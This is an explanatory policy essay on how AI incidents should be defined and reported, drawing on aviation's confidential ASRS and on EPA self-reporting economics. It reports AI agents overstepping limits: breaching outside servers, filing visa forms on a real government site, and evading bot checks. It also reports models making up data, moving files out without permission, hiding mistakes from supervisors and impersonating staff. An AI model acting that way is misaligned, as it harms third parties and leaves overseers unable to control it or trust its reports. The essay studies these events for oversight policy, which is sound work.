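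Other incidents fall into the same gap. OpenAI's agents also breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the American states' threshold for reporting. Because New York and Illinois have essentially copied the definition, the new laws will make companies report incidents faster but won't make them report many more.

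Older American laws do little to define a reportable AI incident. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, but most of the reported AI attacks exposed no personal data. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, find that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if investors, consumers and personal data are unaffected. One federal bill would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

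In Europe, OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, probably because it had signed the code of practice, which makes serious cybersecurity breaches reportable within five days. Such breaches are also reportable under the Commission's guidance.

It is less clear whether the AI Act itself required the report. Nobody died or fell ill, the breach did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and it is a stretch to call the compromise of a company's servers serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta regard the question as open for these reasons and because the Commission's guidance is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) treat the breach as reportable but warn that future breaches may not be. A company less concerned about good relations with EU officials could plausibly have chosen not to report this one.

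A second legal problem is that the Act exempts research, and both companies' break-ins happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were disputing whether the Act covered these events. However, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the Act.

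The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fischer and Presta write that the office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

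The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, although some accounts call this an investigation. A spokesperson said that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In that case, the Commission would not need to prove that the breach was a "serious incident", so it could impose a large fine without settling the definition of that term.

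### Twenty visa applications

The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October are a harder case because they did little damage. A test model had filed them on the real site instead of a practice copy. All 20 were incomplete, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised.

California's law plainly does not cover this episode, and neither does the EU's definition of a serious incident. Even the European guidance on cybersecurity breaches is little help, since the model used a public form as any applicant could. Under the OECD's terms the episode was at most a hazard, and it is hard to identify a serious harm it could plausibly have led to.

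The October guidelines from NIST, NSA and CISA fit much better. One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, as the Hugging Face breach was, but a control incident may involve no hacking. The guidelines mention unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and misuse of physical machinery. They also cover limits that the operator left implicit, which matters for the visa case because the operator may not have thought to tell the model to leave the real State Department alone.

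The definition could still cause disputes because it requires the agent's actions to be "significant", and the agencies have left severity scores for future work. Some people would consider 20 useless forms trivial, while others would say that a model which files official documents with a government without permission has done something significant, whatever the forms contained.

The other word is "uninstructed". If an outsider had hidden text in the practice page telling the model to use the real site (prompt injection), the model might have sent the same 20 applications, but the agencies would count its actions as instructed, and the episode would not primarily be a control incident. The distinction makes sense because an engineer would fix the two problems differently. Hoefer defends it by arguing that manipulating a model is very different from a model crossing a line unprompted. But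 the definition is awkward for deciding what to report, because the company may not know the cause until it has investigated, whereas the aviation list includes cockpit fires regardless of cause.

The White House task force avoids this difficulty by looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (users' tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules) alike, but it lacks a definition as careful as the one in the guidelines.

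Near misses are even harder to classify. If the State Department's site had also been down, the model would have tried to file the forms and failed. That looks like a control near miss, because the attempt would have carried an obvious risk of an actual control incident. If the model had only searched for the real site and then stopped, reasonable people could disagree about whether that created a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, and a test can produce thousands of such cases.

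### Reporting misbehaviour in development

OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment, introduced on 16 September, goes further than either the laws or the federal guidelines. OpenAI defines misalignment as a model's goals or actions diverging from human intentions and values, whether or not this causes harm or breaks a rule.

Along with the framework, OpenAI published six incidents from the previous six months, all involving models still in development. The agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes from the people supervising them. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to itself that encouraged deception. Moving the files would probably qualify as a control incident, but making up data might not unless it broke a limit the operator had set. Anyone who relies on an agent's work would still want to know that it had made up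 data.

None of the six incidents OpenAI published would clearly have triggered a report under a law whose threshold is bodily injury. They are useful for that reason. OpenAI has said that decisions about the pace of AI should depend on evidence that outsiders can examine, but it chose which incidents to publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether the six are typical. The definition would also be a poor basis for a legal duty to report, because read literally, it includes a chatbot diverging from human intentions when it gives a long answer to someone who wanted a short one.

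Later the same week, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, proposed extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and a company's internal use. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies' own announcements, the companies whose systems the agents had entered, and government testers. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws at the time, but those laws seem to have contributed very little to what the public learned.

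The second change is easier to defend. Both the breach of Hugging Face and the visa applications happened in testing, and an agent with internet access can do the same damage whether or not the company has released it. A law limited to models on the market would be like an aviation rule that ignored test flights over a city. Near misses need more care because their number depends almost entirely on the definition used.

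### The case against wide definitions

The first objection to a wide definition is that it would produce too many reports. If one in a thousand of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July had contained an attempt that a safeguard blocked, a duty to report near misses would have produced about 141 reports from that review alone. Other developers constantly run tests on a similar scale.

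Each report also takes skilled work. Somebody has to read the transcript, decide whether the agent meant to do what it did or misread its instructions, and write this up so that a stranger can follow it. The people who can do this are often the people who could be fixing the fault. Ortega worries that a government agency could spend its time on false positives while a serious report waits. Most incidents reported in hospitals hurt nobody, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

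Good testers try to make a model misbehave, so if every case they elicited counted as an incident, the most thorough testers would report the most incidents and might start testing less. California avoids this by excluding deception that a test was designed to elicit. A wider law would need a similar, carefully drafted exception. OpenAI's July test was meant to elicit hacking skills, so an exception for all hacking during hacking tests would have exempted the attack on Hugging Face from reporting.

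These are good arguments against a duty to report everything that "could" have gone wrong, but they are weaker against a short, aviation-style list. Such a list might include an agent that enters an outside computer system without permission, uses login details that nobody gave it, tampers with the records of its own activity, or contacts a public body on its own initiative. A company could check its logs for each of these without estimating anyone's chance of dying. The list would cover the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip, but not an agent that searched for the State Department's website and then stopped.

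The regulator would have to revise a list often, because next year's agents may misbehave in ways that nobody has thought to write down, whereas engines fail in much the same ways from one decade to the next. Lawmakers could keep a general clause for incidents not on the list, with more time to report them and no penalty for an honest misjudgment. The nuclear rules already vary the deadline with severity.

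### Models and agents outside the rules

Even a perfect definition produces reports only from the people it applies to. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of a meeting in May with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of a model's developers, deployers and users as a task for future work. The state laws simply require the frontier developer to report.

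New York's law defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argues that covering only these models leaves out much of the danger. It cites a June experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Models are becoming more efficient, and a cheap one with access to a bank account may be more dangerous than an expensive one that only answers questions.

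Agents make the problem bigger. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the agents people downloaded could operate in unconstrained environments. Matias and Zhang would rather define the risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can reach. They also want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies between the developer and the user. The original developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, usually cannot see how others use it. A clinic that runs such a model on its own computers may be the only party that knows the model got a patient's dose wrong.

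Europe partly meets this objection already, because Article 73 depends on what a system is for and ignores the cost of training it. Elsewhere the coverage is thin. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York had required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. (Illinois passed its law in July.)

Extending the duty down the chain would again produce too many reports, this time from small firms with no compliance staff. Matias and Zhang accept that New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they propose tools that would make reports easier to file. They also note that no agreed standards exist for what an AI incident report should contain, so more reports might not provide much more information.

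A wider reporting duty would also do little about their most alarming example. Someone who uses an open model to spread a worm won't file an incident report, and the model's developer may never find out. The people most likely to notice are the owners of the infected computers, who may not know that AI was involved.

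## Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain about 25 miles short of the runway. All 92 people on board died. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the crew had descended to 1,800 feet before it was safe to do so. A controller had cleared them for the approach, and they took this to mean they could descend at once.

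Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002 that makes the case for confidential reporting, recounts that the pilots realised their mistake after landing and told United's new internal reporting programme. United then warned all its pilots. TWA's pilots heard nothing. (In *Early Warning*, another history of these systems, the United crew were flying in good weather and saw the mountain in time.)

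Linda Connell, who until 2018 ran the reporting system that grew out of the crash, recalls in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, that United had told the FAA its crews found the wording of clearances confusing. Connell says the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". Most accounts say instead that United had no way to pass its warning on. If Connell is right, the warning did leave the company, but aviation lacked someone outside it whose job was to read the warning and pass it on.

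### From the FAA to NASA

The FAA made its first attempt within five months. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), anyone could write to the agency about a hazard or a mistake. If a report arrived within five days, the FAA would not discipline anybody involved, except for reckless flying, crimes, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and accidents. Earlier amnesties had covered only near midair collisions, according to the blog post *FAA History Lesson* (2008). But the reports went to the FAA itself, which could suspend pilots' licences and promised to keep names secret only on written request and as far as the law allowed. AOPA reports that after six months the programme had received no reports.

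The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, wanted a third party to receive the reports. In August 1975 the FAA signed an agreement with NASA, which had researchers studying human error in flight and no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, run by NASA and funded mostly by the FAA. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early summary of its work.

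The 1975 amnesty was in some ways more generous than today's, since it covered everyone involved in a violation and did not require a clean record. The biggest change was that reports went to NASA instead of the FAA. This suggests that pilots cared more about who read their reports than about how generous the amnesty was. The comparison is rough, because the form was not due to reach FAA offices until late May 1975 and the agreement with NASA followed in August, so some pilots may have waited.

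### What happens to a report

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official with a commercial pilot's licence, once flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport without clearance. According to *Safe for Whom?* (Accascina, 2026), a controller had said to "remain clear", but another radio call drowned out part of the message and Accascina understood "you are cleared". No harm resulted, but the same confusion could happen again at a worse moment, so Accascina filed a report.

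Anyone may file, on paper or online. The form has room for a narrative and a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what the staff do next:

1. They stamp the report with the date and time, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
2. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send an alert, without names, to whoever could fix the problem.
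3. They combine reports about the same event and choose some for fuller analysis. An analyst may telephone the reporter to ask what happened.
4. They remove anything that could identify the people involved and return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing. Airports become "ZZZ", which is an old joke among pilots.
5. They put the fully analysed reports into a public database and destroy the originals.

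The system is confidential rather than anonymous so that NASA can telephone reporters to ask questions that their written accounts leave open. NASA knows a reporter's name for a short time and then keeps no record of it.

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of more than 2.3 million reports. There were 8,846 in February 2026, over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. AOPA counted 28 full- and part-time staff in about 2018, when about 94,000 reports were arriving each year. With two readers for each report, each employee would have to read about 27 reports per working day, even if all 28 did nothing else. Most reports can therefore get only a quick look, and about 7% reach the online database.

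Some alerts lead to concrete fixes. After pilots complained of blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert, ASRS sent an alert, and the plant eventually repositioned them. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. But ASRS can't order anyone to act. In its first quarter it issued 130 alert bulletins and received responses to 108, and a response may be only an explanation. When one alert questioned taxi instructions at Charlotte airport, the reply was that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong directions.

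Everyone else learns through CALLBACK, a free monthly bulletin that has printed extracts from reports since 1979. NASA now counts more than 1.5 million reads a year. A student pilot can read about an airline captain's mistake, and the captain's employer can't tell who made it.

### What the protection covers

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two promises that protect people who file ASRS reports. This protection is narrower than pilots suggest when they call a report a "get-out-of-jail-free card", as they sometimes do.

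The first concerns evidence. The FAA will not ask NASA for reports, and it may not use a report, or anything derived from one, to take action against a pilot. The second promise applies when the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for example because a controller saw it on radar. The FAA can then investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

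- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The third condition makes the waiver hard to use twice, because a recorded violation counts against the pilot even if the FAA waived the penalty. A pilot whose penalty was waived for straying into controlled airspace can be fined for doing it again three years later.

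Neither promise covers accidents or crimes. NASA forwards accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporters' names still attached. ASRS is meant for slips, hazards and near misses, and investigators handle crashes separately under their own rules.

Protection from penalties can't be the only reason people file, because AOPA reports that about 42% of reports involve no violation. Those reporters may well have wanted the problem fixed before they next flew the same route.

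### Just culture and the European rule

Safety specialists call the principle behind these exclusions "just culture". An organisation with a just culture does not punish people for honest mistakes that someone with their training and experience could make, but it does punish gross negligence, deliberate violations and destructive acts. It would dismiss a pilot for flying drunk but not for misreading a badly drawn chart. Blaming a pilot for misreading the chart would leave the chart uncorrected and discourage others from reporting their mistakes.

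European Union Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires reporting and protects the people who report. Pilots, engineers, controllers and certain other staff must report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours. Their organisation then normally has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. The organisation must also analyse the event and follow up on any risk it finds. People may report anything else voluntarily.

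In return, an employer may not penalise staff for what they report. National authorities must generally not bring proceedings over an unintended breach that they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law still applies. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or cases where someone has shown both a serious disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility. Someone has to judge whether, for example, a tired engineer who skipped a check falls under these exceptions, and staff have to trust that person's judgment.

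The American waiver and the European rule protect people against different threats. The waiver holds even if the FAA has independent evidence of the violation, but it binds only the FAA. The European rule gives weaker protection from the authorities once they have another source of information, but it also restrains employers, whom employees may fear more than the regulator.

### Did reporting make flying safer?

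Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, estimated the risk of death for a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world:

| Period | One death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

American airlines had an even better record. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. A single event, such as the midair collision over Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025, can noticeably change a figure that small.

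The timing of the fall in accidents gives little reason to credit ASRS in particular. A 2014 aviation safety study by the insurer Allianz put the American rate at 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and below two within ten years, before ASRS existed. Jet airliners were new in 1959, and they became much more reliable as engineers and crews got used to them. The later fall, from about two to about 0.1, happened while ASRS was running. But the worldwide risk has fallen by roughly half or more each decade, and the fall did not obviously speed up after 1976, although an American programme would have only a small effect on worldwide figures.

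Advocates often cite the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which brought together American airlines, unions, manufacturers and government agencies in 1997. The FAA reports that the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so the 83% doesn't measure the effect of CAST alone, still less that of confidential reports. In those years CAST worked largely from past accidents, estimating which remedies would have prevented them.

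Higgins gives most of the credit to shared data, which includes much more than reports. Airlines now analyse recordings from ordinary flights and can see, for instance, that approaches to one runway are getting faster and less aligned. A flight recorder records a fast approach even if the pilot didn't notice it or didn't want to mention it, but it can't record why the crew were hurrying. Pilots give that sort of explanation in their reports to NASA.

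The other possible explanations for safer flying are just as plausible. Collision-avoidance equipment shows two crews how to steer apart, and terrain-warning devices alert a crew to pull up. Simulators let pilots practise emergencies that are too dangerous to practise in the air, and certification rules have become stricter about how aircraft may fail. The effects of such changes are hard to separate. For example, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the TWA crash prompted calls for terrain warnings, changes in controllers' communications and confidential reporting. If fewer airliners flew into mountains afterwards, any of these three reforms could have contributed.

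NASA says ASRS helped to bring about several changes, including collision-avoidance equipment, crew training that encourages junior pilots to speak up, and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation at critical stages of flight. Crashes also contributed to each of these changes. Before a 1974 accident at Charlotte, for example, the crew chatted about politics and used cars during the approach. The reports may have shown that such lapses were common, which a single crash could not, but the crashes already gave regulators reasons to act.

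Showing that confidential reporting improves safety would require a comparison. Britain started a similar system in 1982 and Canada in 1985, so a statistician could in principle check whether safety in each country improved faster after its system began. But fatal crashes are so rare that the result would probably be mostly noise. The evidence is better in cybersecurity because identity theft is much more common.

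The case for ASRS therefore rests on individual repairs, for which the evidence is strong. After someone reported the glare, for example, the plant moved its mirrors. NASA calls the number of crashes such repairs prevented "unknowable". Reporting probably contributed to the fall in deaths, since it is hard to believe that thousands of corrected hazards made no difference, but nobody can say whether its share was 2% or 30%. This evidence is too weak to support the argument that AI needs incident reporting because reporting made flying safe.

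### SAFE, a proposal for AI agents

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, a week-old industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) names Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat as the lead drafters. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which invited comments on the draft, cites ASRS as an example of what safety-critical industries have learned.

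Members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. They would also report certain near misses, and keep the prompts, the record of the agent's actions and the credentials it used. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the timetable:

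- Members tell affected organisations as soon as possible.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate.
- They report on repairs within 90 days.

The rules for what to report are good because they name recognisable events, as aviation's mandatory list does, and do not depend on what anyone intended. A company that believed its test environment was sealed, as Anthropic did, would still have to report.

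The resemblance to ASRS is looser than the sponsors suggest. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a system for responding to "flight accidents", but its protections exclude accidents. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its flight recorder. The idea is sensible, but it comes from crash investigation and routine flight-data analysis, whereas ASRS relies on people's own accounts. Pilots who report to NASA through ASRS also never have to publish anything.

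SAFE also has no formal safe harbor. The FAA could offer pilots a waiver because it controlled the penalties, but an industry alliance cannot control what regulators or courts do with a disclosure. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But the companies with the best-known incidents had not joined. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance. In September the alliance became part of the Linux Foundation (Linux Foundation, 2026), and it was still asking for comments on SAFE on its website (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*).

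### Who would play NASA?

Accascina thinks the comparison with ASRS is sound but that the draft leaves out the most important part of ASRS, a public recipient with no commercial interest and no power to punish. SAFE would be built around its member organisations, and government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". The draft includes a promise that no single vendor will control the findings, but the findings could still reflect a bias that vendors share, because several of the drafters sell security products and SAFE would recommend security controls.

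NASA's 2002 paper raised similar worries about the reporting programmes that airlines run for their own staff. Fear of liability can distort a company's internal inquiry, and managers may be tempted to hold back information that makes the company look bad or helps its competitors. SAFE would share lessons between firms, which such programmes do not, but members could still leave awkward details out of their reports.

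Accascina suggests making lessons public by default while keeping individual reports confidential. Exceptions would be narrow, documented and temporary, and the company involved would not decide alone what is safe to publish. Public institutions such as the OECD would help define the categories and spread the lessons, but would have no veto or access to confidential reports. This goes only a small way toward answering a large objection, because in aviation NASA's staff read every report. A closer equivalent to NASA would be a public agency, perhaps NIST, that receives the reports itself and has no regulatory power.

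### Stray aircraft and stray models

Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on Accascina's article, raised a harder problem: outsiders often don't know that a model has misbehaved until its developer chooses to tell them, whereas air traffic controllers can see a stray aircraft whether or not the pilot reports it. Flores asked what leverage SAFE would have over companies in that position, and doubted that lawmakers would offer them immunity after the summer's break-ins. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record, which doesn't exist now.

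That reply doesn't really address visibility, which affects the incentive to report. A pilot who has strayed into controlled airspace knows that a controller may have noticed, so a waiver is worth spending ten minutes on a form. A developer that is fairly sure nobody else has noticed an incident gains little from immunity and could lose a lot by reporting.

The contrast is less sharp than Flores suggests. In 1974, no controller stopped the United crew from descending too low. Outsiders also sometimes catch stray models, as Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute did in the summer of 2026. SAFE's draft invites cloud providers, toolmakers and independent researchers to take part, and they could report what a developer missed or would rather not mention. For AI, reports from outside the developer may prove the most valuable.

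### Protecting pilots and protecting companies

ASRS protects individuals who make mistakes, whereas SAFE would collect reports from organisations. Aviation also has precedents for protecting companies. Under a rule summarised by the US Department of Transportation, the FAA will not use flight data from an approved monitoring programme to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) covers manufacturers that report their own apparent breaches of its rules. Both programmes deal with firms that the FAA already licenses and inspects, so it has other ways to find out what they are doing. Evidence from aviation alone cannot show whether lighter penalties would persuade AI companies to report.

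Confidentiality is also harder to provide for a company than for a pilot. Thousands of airline pilots write to NASA every month, and removing the name and airport from a report usually hides the writer well enough. Only a few companies train the most capable models. If a bulletin described an unreleased model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in July, rivals could probably guess whose it was.

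At an AI company, the closest equivalent to a pilot is the engineer who set up the test or read the transcript. ASRS receives reports directly from the person who made the mistake, often within days, whereas a company's report to SAFE would probably pass through managers and lawyers first. Engineers could write to an outside body themselves, but an American-style waiver would do little for them, because they hold no licence that a regulator could suspend. They have more to fear from their employer, and only the European aviation model limits what an employer can do.

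## Why a company would report itself

A driver who scrapes a parked car and flees usually faces a worse penalty than one who stays or leaves a note. Many people would leave a note anyway, but legislators have not relied on that. Economists have studied this kind of incentive since the early 1990s, mostly with polluting factories in mind. Their work shows fairly precisely when a company will report something it could have kept quiet. This matters for AI because, as Fischer and Presta observe, AI companies now decide how, when and what to report.

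### The price of silence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out the basic model. A firm has caused some harm. If it keeps quiet, the regulator examines it with probability p, and if the regulator does, the firm pays a penalty s. On average, then, silence costs p × s. If the firm reports itself, it pays a smaller penalty, r, for certain, and the regulator leaves it alone. A firm that cares only about its average cost will report when

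r ≤ p × s

Suppose 100 factories store a dangerous solvent and 20 of them have let some leak into the ground. The penalty for a leak is $10 million. An inspection costs the regulator $100,000 and always finds a leak if there is one. The regulator inspects 30 factories at random, so p is 0.3 and a leaking factory pays $3 million on average. The regulator typically catches six of the 20 and collects $60 million.

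The regulator now offers a fixed penalty of $3 million to any factory that reports a leak. All 20 accept, assuming that a firm tells the truth when it has nothing to gain either way. A cautious regulator would set the penalty slightly lower. Together the 20 factories still pay $60 million. A factory deciding whether to buy better tanks still expects a leak to cost it $3 million, so it takes as much care as before. But the regulator now has only 80 factories to check. Inspecting 30% of them takes 24 inspections instead of 30, which saves $600,000.

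Kaplow and Shavell prove that any enforcement scheme without self-reporting can be replaced by one with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour at a lower cost. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known amount instead of risking an uncertain penalty. But the saving depends on how the regulator looks for offenders. For example, self-reporting doesn't reduce the cost of a camera that films every lorry leaving a site, because the camera films them all however many drivers confess.

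The public may gain more from the clean-up. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that a firm that reports its violation always cleans up, while one that hides it does so only if the authorities catch it. In the example, self-reporting raises the number of repaired leaks from six to 20. The extra repairs matter much more to people who drink the groundwater than the six inspections do. The same applies to AI, since a company that doesn't know an AI model has stolen its passwords will keep using them.

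The regulator finds nothing in the 24 remaining inspections, because every factory with a leak has already reported it. The inspections are still necessary, though a finance minister might reasonably question them, because without them p would fall to zero and the factories would stop reporting.

### When only the developer can see

The solvent example assumes a regulator that can find a leak by looking. Suppose instead that the violation is an AI agent's unauthorised action during a private test, and that the chance of anybody outside the company finding out is one in 1,000. Hiding the violation would then cost the company $10,000 on average, so it would not accept a higher penalty for reporting. For the company to accept a $3 million penalty for reporting, the government would have to raise the penalty for hiding an incident to $3 billion. California's SB 53 caps its civil penalties at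 $1 million per violation. At those odds, hiding a violation would cost at most $1,000 on average, which might be less than a lawyer would charge to review the report.

In reality the company's position is worse, because a regulator can waive a fine but not lawsuits, bad publicity or lost customers. Suppose these cost $2 million whenever an incident becomes public, whether the company reports it or someone else discovers it. The company then reports only if r + $2 million is no more than p × $12 million.

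| Chance of detection | Highest penalty a firm will accept for reporting | The same, if publicity and lawsuits cost $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3 million | $1.6 million |
| 17% (one in six) | $1.7 million | Nothing |
| 1% | $100,000 | Would need to receive about $1.9 million |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | Would need to receive about $2 million |

With these invented numbers, waiving all penalties gives a company enough reason to report itself only if the chance of detection is at least about one in six. Below that, the government would have to pay companies to come forward. A company caught hiding something usually suffers more than one that reported it, which would lower the threshold. But when detection is very unlikely, a company expects almost no penalty, so a waiver gives it little reason to report.

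Decency may be part of why Anthropic reported the visa applications and the false police tip, which it had found itself. Companies also face the risk that an incident will come out years later, because transcripts stay on servers and employees change jobs. A 5% chance of exposure each year adds up to about 23% over five years. Anthropic's fourth break-in came out after seven months because METR asked for files. A company planning to sell shares also has to consider investors, who can sue if it hides a material problem, and Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, according to Hoefer's article. These pressures vary between developers, and a private company with loyal staff and no outside evaluators might feel very little of any of them.

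### Raising the odds

If the waiver can't persuade companies to report themselves, governments can try to raise p, the chance that an unreported incident is discovered. They could require developers to keep complete logs of what their agents do and let outsiders read a sample. They could also make it harder for companies to keep incidents secret. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, goes further by paying informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

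Outsiders can also watch for agents on the public internet. *Incident Investigations*, a series from the independent AI research organisation Transluce, reports on agents that people have seen there. In October 2026 its volunteers described agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that had tried to get round website restrictions, including bot checks, while working through benchmark tests. The volunteers did not establish that any attempt had succeeded. Another post from the same day described what might be a new task for agents, searching historical newspapers in five archives, but it could not identify the model or the operator. Such a sighting does little to raise the economists' p, because nobody can penalise an unknown operator.

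Detection works much better when the target recognizes what it is seeing and knows whose agent was involved. In October 2026, during an outside evaluation of how AI models behave, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events, all involving the testing company Trajectory Labs, and reports that the agents accessed no private data. A website's owner can see requests to its server, and a company running a test can read its agents' transcripts. Each side therefore had evidence it could publish and knew that the other did too. Trajectory would have gained little by keeping quiet, with or without a waiver.

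Epoch studies AI, so it was better placed than most victims to notice an incident. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into earlier in the year noticed nothing. The Epoch events also did little damage, so we can't infer from them whether either side would have been as open about something that could cost it tens of millions of dollars.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies a version of this bargain since 1995 under its Audit Policy. NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble?*, a guide for metal finishers, explains that the policy is a formal statement of incentives and conditions rather than a law.

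An EPA penalty generally combines the money a firm saved by breaking a rule with an extra amount that reflects how serious the violation was. The agency waives all of the extra amount if the firm found the violation through systematic checks, and 75% if it found the violation another way. In either case the firm must disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent another. The EPA refuses the waiver if an inspector was already investigating, if the same site had a similar violation in the previous three years or if the violation caused serious actual harm. Even when it grants the waiver, the EPA can still collect the money the firm saved. This last rule is good because a firm could otherwise profit by going without an expensive filter for years and then confessing.

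Companies have used the policy mostly to disclose minor violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, a 2004 paper by Pfaff and Sanchirico, examined every case in the policy's docket from 1994 to 1999. According to a summary in *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping, such as a factory's failure to file a form. Pfaff and Sanchirico suspect that companies keep quiet about significant violations because the policy offers them a bad deal. That fits the model, since a serious leak can bring lawsuits that the EPA can't waive. A more innocent explanation is that large companies break paperwork rules far more often than they cause serious pollution. Both are probably true, but an AI reporting scheme that worked the same way would receive many reports of late forms and few reports of break-ins.

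The evidence on what happened to companies after they reported themselves is more favourable. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examined whether self-reporting is a reliable sign that a company polices itself properly. It found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to comply better with the rules and improve their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted enforcement away from these firms, and the results suggest they were right to do so.

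In an earlier version of the work, from 2008, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to police themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But they found strong evidence of this improvement only among facilities with clean records, and none among those with a history of problems.

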